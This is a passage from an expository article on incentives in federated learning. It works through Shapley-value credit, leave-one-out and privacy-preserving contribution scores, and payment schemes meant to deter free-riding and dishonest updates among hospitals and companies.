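The server could try to protect the strong client's lead by limiting its rivals' models, but the limit would have to be very tight. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's example of two moderately similar services, a company would accept its rival improving by at most four times as much as it does itself. If accuracy translates directly into lower costs, the rival could improve by less than 0.2 points. A rival that could gain nine points from the pooled data would then have almost no reason to join.

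Reward schemes can undervalue clients whose data are strong because they are unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all of a client's records are equally valuable, and acknowledge that this is a significant limitation. Kong and colleagues rank clients on a validation set that reflects the whole federation. A children's hospital's model might do badly on a validation set of mostly adult patients, so the hospital would rank last and receive nothing from the others, even if it had the only examples of a rare tumour.

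### When a worse model affects patients

Giving a client a worse model may harm people other than the client. If a hospital receives a model that is 85% accurate when a 93% accurate one is available, the model will make about 800 more errors in every 10,000 cases. Those errors may affect patients, who had no say in how much data the hospital contributed.

A small hospital might also have no more data to contribute. The smallest hospital in the Brazilian study appeared to gain the most from the shared model. Even if it had contributed all its data, a server that rewarded the amount of data would have given it one of the worst models, and this would not have led it to contribute more.

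Measuring how fully each client takes part would be fairer. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, contribution was the share of rounds a client joined, which ranged from about half to all. Final accuracy correlated closely with this share (0.94), and every client did at least as well as it would have alone. A small hospital that joined every round would have earned the full reward. But a client could join every round and still train on only its least valuable records.

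Accuracy shaping avoids the harm if every client responds as the theory predicts, because then nobody receives a worse model. But clients have to believe the server would carry out its threat. In the self-driving example, the agency would have to be willing to let a company use a model it knew would cause more accidents. If companies expect the agency to back down, they can go back to free-riding.

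Wu and colleagues recognise that rewarding contribution can conflict with treating clients equally, and recommend more generous sharing among non-profit organisations and government agencies. That would suit many hospitals, but it would also reduce the pressure on them to contribute.

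## Paying for contributions: Shapley values and transfers

A federation could instead give every client the best model and pay the larger contributors. Patients at a small hospital would then be no worse off for its having few records. But the clients would first have to agree on what each contribution was worth. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

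### Dividing the credit among three clients

Suppose clients A, B and C could train a model in any combination, with these results:

| Clients whose data the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 80% |
| B or C | 60% |
| A with either B or C | 84% |
| B and C | 66% |
| All three | 86% |

A client's Shapley value is the average rise in accuracy when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the clients could join one at a time. If A comes first, accuracy rises by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. If A comes second, it rises by 24, and if A comes last, by 20. These cases are equally likely, so A's value is 24.7 points. B adds 10 points if it comes first, 4 if it comes second after A, 6 if it comes second after C, and 2 if it comes last, for an average of 5.7. C's value is the same as B's. The three values add up to 36 points, the whole rise from 50% to 86%.

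*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* gives the general formula for *n* clients:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

Here *S* runs over every group that leaves out client *i*, and *u* is the accuracy a group can reach. The factor in front is the chance that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order of the clients.

A's credit is more than four times B's, but A gains only six points by joining, from 80% to 86%. B and C each gain 26 points, from 60% to 86%.

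If taking part costs each client the equivalent of ten points, A will stay out. B and C would then train alone too, because they would gain only six points from each other. If A joined, B and C would each be 16 points better off after costs, so they could pay A the four points it needs and still keep most of their gain.

The Shapley values of accuracy do not determine how much B and C should pay. The clients' gains over their local models total 58 points. If the clients divided this total in proportion to their credits, B and C would each pay A 16.9 points. With a cost of ten points, B and C would then be slightly worse off than if they trained alone.

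The clients could also apply the Shapley formula to the gains themselves. A pair that includes A gains 28 points over its members' local models, and B and C together gain 12. The formula gives A 24.7 of the 58 points (the same figure as before, by coincidence) and the others 16.7 each. To reach that division, B and C would each pay A 9.3 points. This version accounts for what each client could do alone, so it suits a voluntary federation better. Both calculations assume that a point of accuracy is worth the same to every client and that A loses nothing when B and C improve.

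### Estimating the values without retraining

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a separate model for every group of clients. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives 3,628,800 retrainings for ten clients, but this is the number of orders in which the clients can be added. Many orders produce the same groups, which don't need to be retrained each time.

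The usual shortcut is to rebuild the smaller groups' models from updates that the clients have already sent:

1. The server keeps every client's update from a round.
2. For each group, it combines only that group's updates with the model from the start of the round.
3. It measures the accuracy of each resulting model on a test set.
4. It puts these accuracies into the Shapley formula, then adds up or averages each client's scores over all rounds.

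With ten clients and 100 rounds, the server runs about 100,000 quick tests and does no extra training. It can run fewer tests by randomly sampling the orders in which clients are added, and by stopping partway through an order once new clients hardly change the accuracy.

A model rebuilt without A's latest update still contains what the federation learned from A in earlier rounds, so it does not show what would have happened if A had never joined. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) also points out that researchers have no agreed true value to check such scores against.

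### How far the scores can move

*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on the aggregation rule. It calculated each client's share of the credit under eight rules, including federated averaging and the median, in 324 combinations of dataset, data split, amount of local training and random seed. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a client's share typically had a standard deviation of five to seven percentage points across the rules. If the clients were dividing €1 million, a five-point shift would move €50,000. Each client would therefore have a reason to argue for the rule that paid it the most, even if another rule produced a better model.

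Their remedy is to pick one of five rules at random in every round, repeat the whole training 30 times and average the scores. The standard deviation between runs fell to about one point or less on CIFAR-10. Compared with an average over the eight fixed rules, the result was closer to their benchmark in 85% of the combinations. Geimer and colleagues write that the distance to the benchmark fell by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but in their averages for 36 settings, it fell that much in only three.

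The benchmark was each client's share of the records. That may be reasonable when all the records come from one clean dataset, but it can't be used to test whether the scores reflect how clean or unusual a client's data is. Capturing those differences is the main reason to use the scores instead of counting records.

Repeating the training is also expensive. Federated OpenFold3 took nearly a month to train, so 30 repetitions would take more than two years.

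*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that contribution scores vary even with a fixed aggregation rule, because both the training and the shortcuts used to compute the scores involve chance. It also proposes scoring clients on how much they improve the model's reliability and resilience to attack. Clients would then have to agree on how much weight to give each relative to accuracy.

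### Scoring clients when the updates are hidden

The rebuilding method requires the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) work out what the participants can still measure. Everyone knows the model before and after a round. Each client also knows its own update, so it can add that update to the old model or subtract it from the new one.

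A client's leave-one-out score is the accuracy lost when its update is missing. If the three clients' training took a single round, A's score would be 86 − 66 = 20, and B and C would score two each. A would get 83% of the credit, compared with 69% under the Shapley value. Leave-one-out can also fail badly when data overlap. If two clients had identical records, removing either might change nothing, so both could score zero.

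Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' Fair-Private score averages the leave-one-out figure with what the client alone adds to the old model, then rescales the averages to add up to the total, here 36 points. The average is (20 + 30)/2 = 25 for A and six each for B and C. Rescaling gives A 24.3 points and the others 5.8 each, very close to the Shapley values.

But only A can calculate A's score, so A could inflate it. The Everybody-Else score avoids this by averaging the other clients' reports, so A's score comes from B and C. Each client reports how much better the full model is than the old model plus its own update, and how much better the full model without its update is than the old model.

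In the example, this gives A 15.2 of the 36 points and B and C 10.4 each. The ranking is right, but A loses nearly 40% of its credit. Clients can also still cheat indirectly. If B reported zero for both of its figures, A's and C's scores would fall, and the rescaling would raise B's credit from 10.4 points to 18.

In tests on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, both scores gave client rankings closer to the Shapley ranking than leave-one-out did. A good ranking may be enough to spot a careless client. But payments also depend on the size of the gaps between clients' scores, and Everybody-Else shrinks those gaps severely in the three-client example.

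### Whose test data decide

All these scores depend on the cases used to measure accuracy. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that a representative test set exists, and suggest building one from artificial records that each client generates to resemble its real ones. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* lists the need to agree on a test set and the amount of computation required as the two main obstacles to using Shapley values.

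Suppose a children's hospital's data raise the shared model's accuracy by 20 points for children and lower it by one point for adults. If 10% of the test cases are children, the hospital's data raise the overall score by 1.1 points. If only 2% are children, the same data lower the score by about 0.6 points, and the other hospitals could argue that the children's hospital owes them money. Clients with unusual data therefore have to negotiate over the test set before they can know whether joining will pay.

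### Splitting the income from a model

*Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* examines how different ways of scoring clients would affect how much data they supply. The clients earn money from services that use the shared model and split the money according to their scores. Each client weighs its share against a loss of privacy that grows with the number of records it uses.

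The paper simulates five clients with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs each, some of them mislabelled. Dividing the income equally gave clients with clean labels no reason to contribute more than the others. They contributed more when their share depended on the number of correctly labelled records, leave-one-out scores or Shapley values. Leave-one-out tended to produce the best model because it drew the most data in total. But when all five clients had equally clean data, three contributed nothing because the other two had already collected most of the income.

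These results depend on a curve fitted to a limited number of training runs, because testing every possible set of contributions would have taken 10²⁰ runs. They also assume that the server knows how many records each client used. A client might copy its records to inflate this number. According to the paper, leave-one-out and Shapley scores should discourage this, because copies should add little accuracy.

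### Paying each client what its data cost

Procaccia and colleagues ask how to get enough data at the lowest cost, leaving credit aside. In their model, each client wants a model that, with high probability, is accurate enough on the client's own cases. The client gains nothing from further accuracy. Each record costs its owner a fixed amount.

Suppose there are only two kinds of case, and Alice and Bob both need a model that handles both kinds correctly. Alice meets the first kind 99% of the time, and Bob meets the second kind 99% of the time. If each supplies one record, there is a 98% chance that the two records cover both kinds. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs about 390 records for the same chance. This arrangement is wasteful but stable, because Bob is satisfied and Alice can't manage with fewer records unless Bob contributes.

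Alice and Bob could also settle on one record each, but in other cases every stable arrangement takes far more work than necessary. Procaccia and colleagues construct an example where Bob's records could save Alice from checking many kinds of case herself, but any model under consideration is already accurate enough for Bob. He therefore contributes nothing, like a hospital whose local model already meets its needs. As the accuracy requirement gets stricter, the ratio of the total work to the minimum possible grows without limit.

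A central planner could assign contributions instead, but finding the plan that needs the fewest records is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Even with a single client, it is hard to check whether a given number of records is enough. Procaccia and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a total under linear constraints, to find a good enough plan. In tests on handwritten characters with five to 50 candidate models, the resulting plans required 1.7 to 4.2 times as many records as the smallest possible plan.

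The planner must know what each client's data look like to calculate the plan, and a client might lie to get a smaller assignment. Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by paying each client exactly what its assigned records cost, plus or minus a fixed sum. A client then gains nothing from a smaller assignment, and a lie could only make the model less suitable for its own cases. They prove that, for two clients and under certain conditions, no other payment based only on the assigned contributions removes the incentive to lie.

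The proof assumes that the planner knows the cost of a record and can make clients supply what it assigns. Reimbursing a hospital's costs removes one reason to stay out but gives the hospital no share of the benefit it creates for others. A company would also need compensation for the advantage it gives its rivals.

### Paying for a typical mix of data

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, pay clients for making their data more like a published reference mix. The distance from that mix is

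δₖ = ½ Σᵢ |pₖ(i) − p(i)|

where pₖ(i) is the share of client *k*'s records with label *i*, and p(i) is the share in the reference. If a tenth of the scans in the reference show a tumour, a general hospital with 12% has a distance of 0.02. A cancer centre with 60% has a distance of 0.5.

The client's payment rises with

Q/(Φδₖ² + Φδⱼ² + Υ)

Here *j* is another client picked at random, *Q* is a sum of money chosen by whoever wants the model, and Φ and Υ are constants from a bound on the difference in quality between the two clients' models. Each client collects extra records of the labels it lacks until the next improvement would cost more than it earns.

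In Pang and colleagues' simulation of the payments, a client earned less on average when its effort differed from the level predicted to be best. But they assumed how quickly effort reduces the distance, so the test mainly checks the theory's predictions under that assumption.

This rule could disadvantage a client with unusual data. Even if the cancer centre held most of the federation's tumour scans, it would have to collect many ordinary scans to earn the full payment. The distance also doesn't measure whether labels are correct, so a general hospital that labels its scans carelessly could score better than a specialist hospital that labels them carefully.

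### Getting clients to report their costs honestly

Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, start from the same free-riding problem as Karimireddy and colleagues. In their model, a client training alone with *m* records faces a total loss of

K/m + cm

where *K* measures how hard the task is and *c* is the cost of a record. The loss is lowest at √(K/c) records. The server requires each client to use that many in the federation too, and fines it for using more or fewer.

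A client could escape the fine by exaggerating its costs. If it reported four times its true cost, the server would expect half as many records. To discourage this, FACT adds a contest. Each client pays a fee equal to the gain it would otherwise have made by joining. The server then sorts the clients into random groups of three. In each group, the client that reported the middle cost wins three times the average fee, with its own fee counted as zero. If nine clients each pay 10, the three winners receive 26.7 each and the server keeps the other 10. The losers end up as well off as if they had trained alone.

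A client is most likely to win if it reports a cost near the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients know nothing about one another's costs. Each client therefore believes its own cost is as likely to be above another client's as below it, so its best strategy is to report its true cost.

A hospital with a large, well-organized archive may well know that its cost per record is unusually low. If only a tenth of clients have lower costs, it has an 18% chance of winning when it reports its cost honestly. By claiming a typical cost, it could raise that chance to 50% and have to use fewer records. The contest therefore works least well for the clients whose contributions matter most.

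The experiments can't reveal this problem because Bornstein and colleagues drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each client's own true cost, so an honest report was always the typical one. Under that assumption, clients did best by reporting honestly, both in tests with 16 clients on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and in a test with ten simulated hospitals classifying photographs of skin lesions. In the hospital test, FACT lowered the clients' total loss by about 66% compared with training alone. The proofs also assume that all clients have the same kind of data, send honest updates and do not collude.

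### Competitors that send bad updates

A company can also harm its rivals by joining and sending bad updates. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study clients that want to maximise

(average error of the other clients) − λ × (own error)

where λ measures how much a client cares about its own accuracy compared with damaging others.

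In the simplest case, each client sends an estimate of the same number and the server averages them. A client can add random noise to its estimate, then remove the noise's effect from the average it gets back. This keeps its own result accurate but makes everyone else's worse. As long as the others give the average any weight, adding more noise always helps the cheating client. No stable outcome exists with a limited amount of noise, and cooperation becomes worthless.

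Dorner and colleagues propose charging each client in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message:

C × ‖mᵢ − m̄‖²

The server then returns the money by subtracting the other clients' average charge from each client's bill. With three clients, noise that raises the others' squared error by 1 raises the cheating client's net bill by 3*C*, so cheating is unprofitable if *C* is above one-third. With ten clients, *C* only has to be above 1/80. If everyone is honest, the expected net payment is zero.

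That expectation assumes that all clients have the same amount of data and that nobody knows in advance whose data will be unusual. A client that knows its data are unlike everyone else's can expect to lose money if it reports honestly. For example, suppose three honest clients send 2, 2 and 5, and *C* is 1. The average is 3, so their charges are 1, 1 and 4. After redistribution, the third client pays a net 3 and the other two each receive a net 1.5.

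Dorner and colleagues also tested the charge on neural networks trained on handwriting and tweets from many people. They added noise to the updates from a third of the writers. When the charge was large enough, these writers did best with almost no noise. On the handwriting data, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006, while heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042.

For clients that can't exchange money, the server could instead send a less accurate result to anyone whose message looked suspicious. Dorner and colleagues found a gap in the original proof of this version when they used a language model to help formalise it in the proof-checking language Lean. A client that ignores the server's result completely can send unlimited noise without being hurt by the penalty, so the corrected proof requires every client to rely on the shared result at least a little. A company with an excellent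 local model may not need to, so a financial penalty would deter it better than a less accurate result.

### Exaggeration without rivalry

Clients may send misleading updates even when they have no wish to harm one another. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example in which four clients train a model with a single parameter. The best values for the clients are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and errors count three times as heavily in the last client's loss as in the others'. With honest updates, the shared model settles at 1.25. If the client at 0 multiplies its updates by three, the model settles at about 0.94. This lowers that client's loss by 44% and doubles the loss that the client at 2 incurs from its distance to the model.

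Their remedy is to charge clients for large updates. Each pays in proportion to

‖mᵢ‖² − (average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients)

If three clients send updates of lengths 1, 1 and 3, the third pays 8 units and the others receive 4 each. For losses with a single smooth minimum, Chakarov and colleagues prove that a client does best by being nearly honest if the others are honest. They also show that payments become small in large federations if the clients' data do not differ too much.

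In experiments on handwriting, tweets and Shakespeare, one of three clients could cheat by multiplying its updates by up to three. Without the charge, cheating clearly helped that client on the handwriting and Shakespeare data but only slightly on the tweets. A large enough charge removed the benefit on all three datasets. On the handwriting data, the charge also worked with federated averaging and with the median.

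This rule cannot distinguish a large honest update from an exaggerated one either. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may send large updates because the shared model fits its patients poorly. The rule also requires the server to have the size of each client's update, which basic secure aggregation hides.

### Where the money would come from

The payment rules differ in who would have to provide the money.

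| Rule | Who pays | Do payments balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting income by contribution score | Users of the clients' services | Yes, if there is income |
| Reimbursing data costs (Procaccia and colleagues) | The planner, who can recover some of it through fixed fees | Not by themselves |
| Paying for a typical mix (Pang and colleagues) | Whoever wants the shared model | No |
| Contest over reported costs (Bornstein and colleagues) | The other clients | The server keeps a surplus |
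| Charges on updates (Dorner and colleagues; Chakarov and colleagues) | The other clients | Yes |

The two rules under which payments between clients sum to zero are designed to punish dishonesty, not to reward valuable data. Under either, an honest specialist could end up paying the clients it helps. Splitting income from the model could reward such a client, but many hospitals would use the model only for their own patients and have no sales income to split. The small hospitals that gained most would then have to pay the large ones out of their own budgets.

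Procaccia and colleagues consider an outside budget or some form of cost sharing necessary for clients to report their data honestly under a nearly optimal plan. A public grant could provide the outside budget, but MELLODDY's grant supported the whole project and did not reward companies according to the value of their data.

It is unclear whether any working federation pays clients by measured contribution. The published accounts of MELLODDY, TuneLab and Federated OpenFold3 do not mention such payments, although private contracts may include them. In TuneLab and Federated OpenFold3, clients receive access to a model as their reward, which does not require calculating Shapley values.
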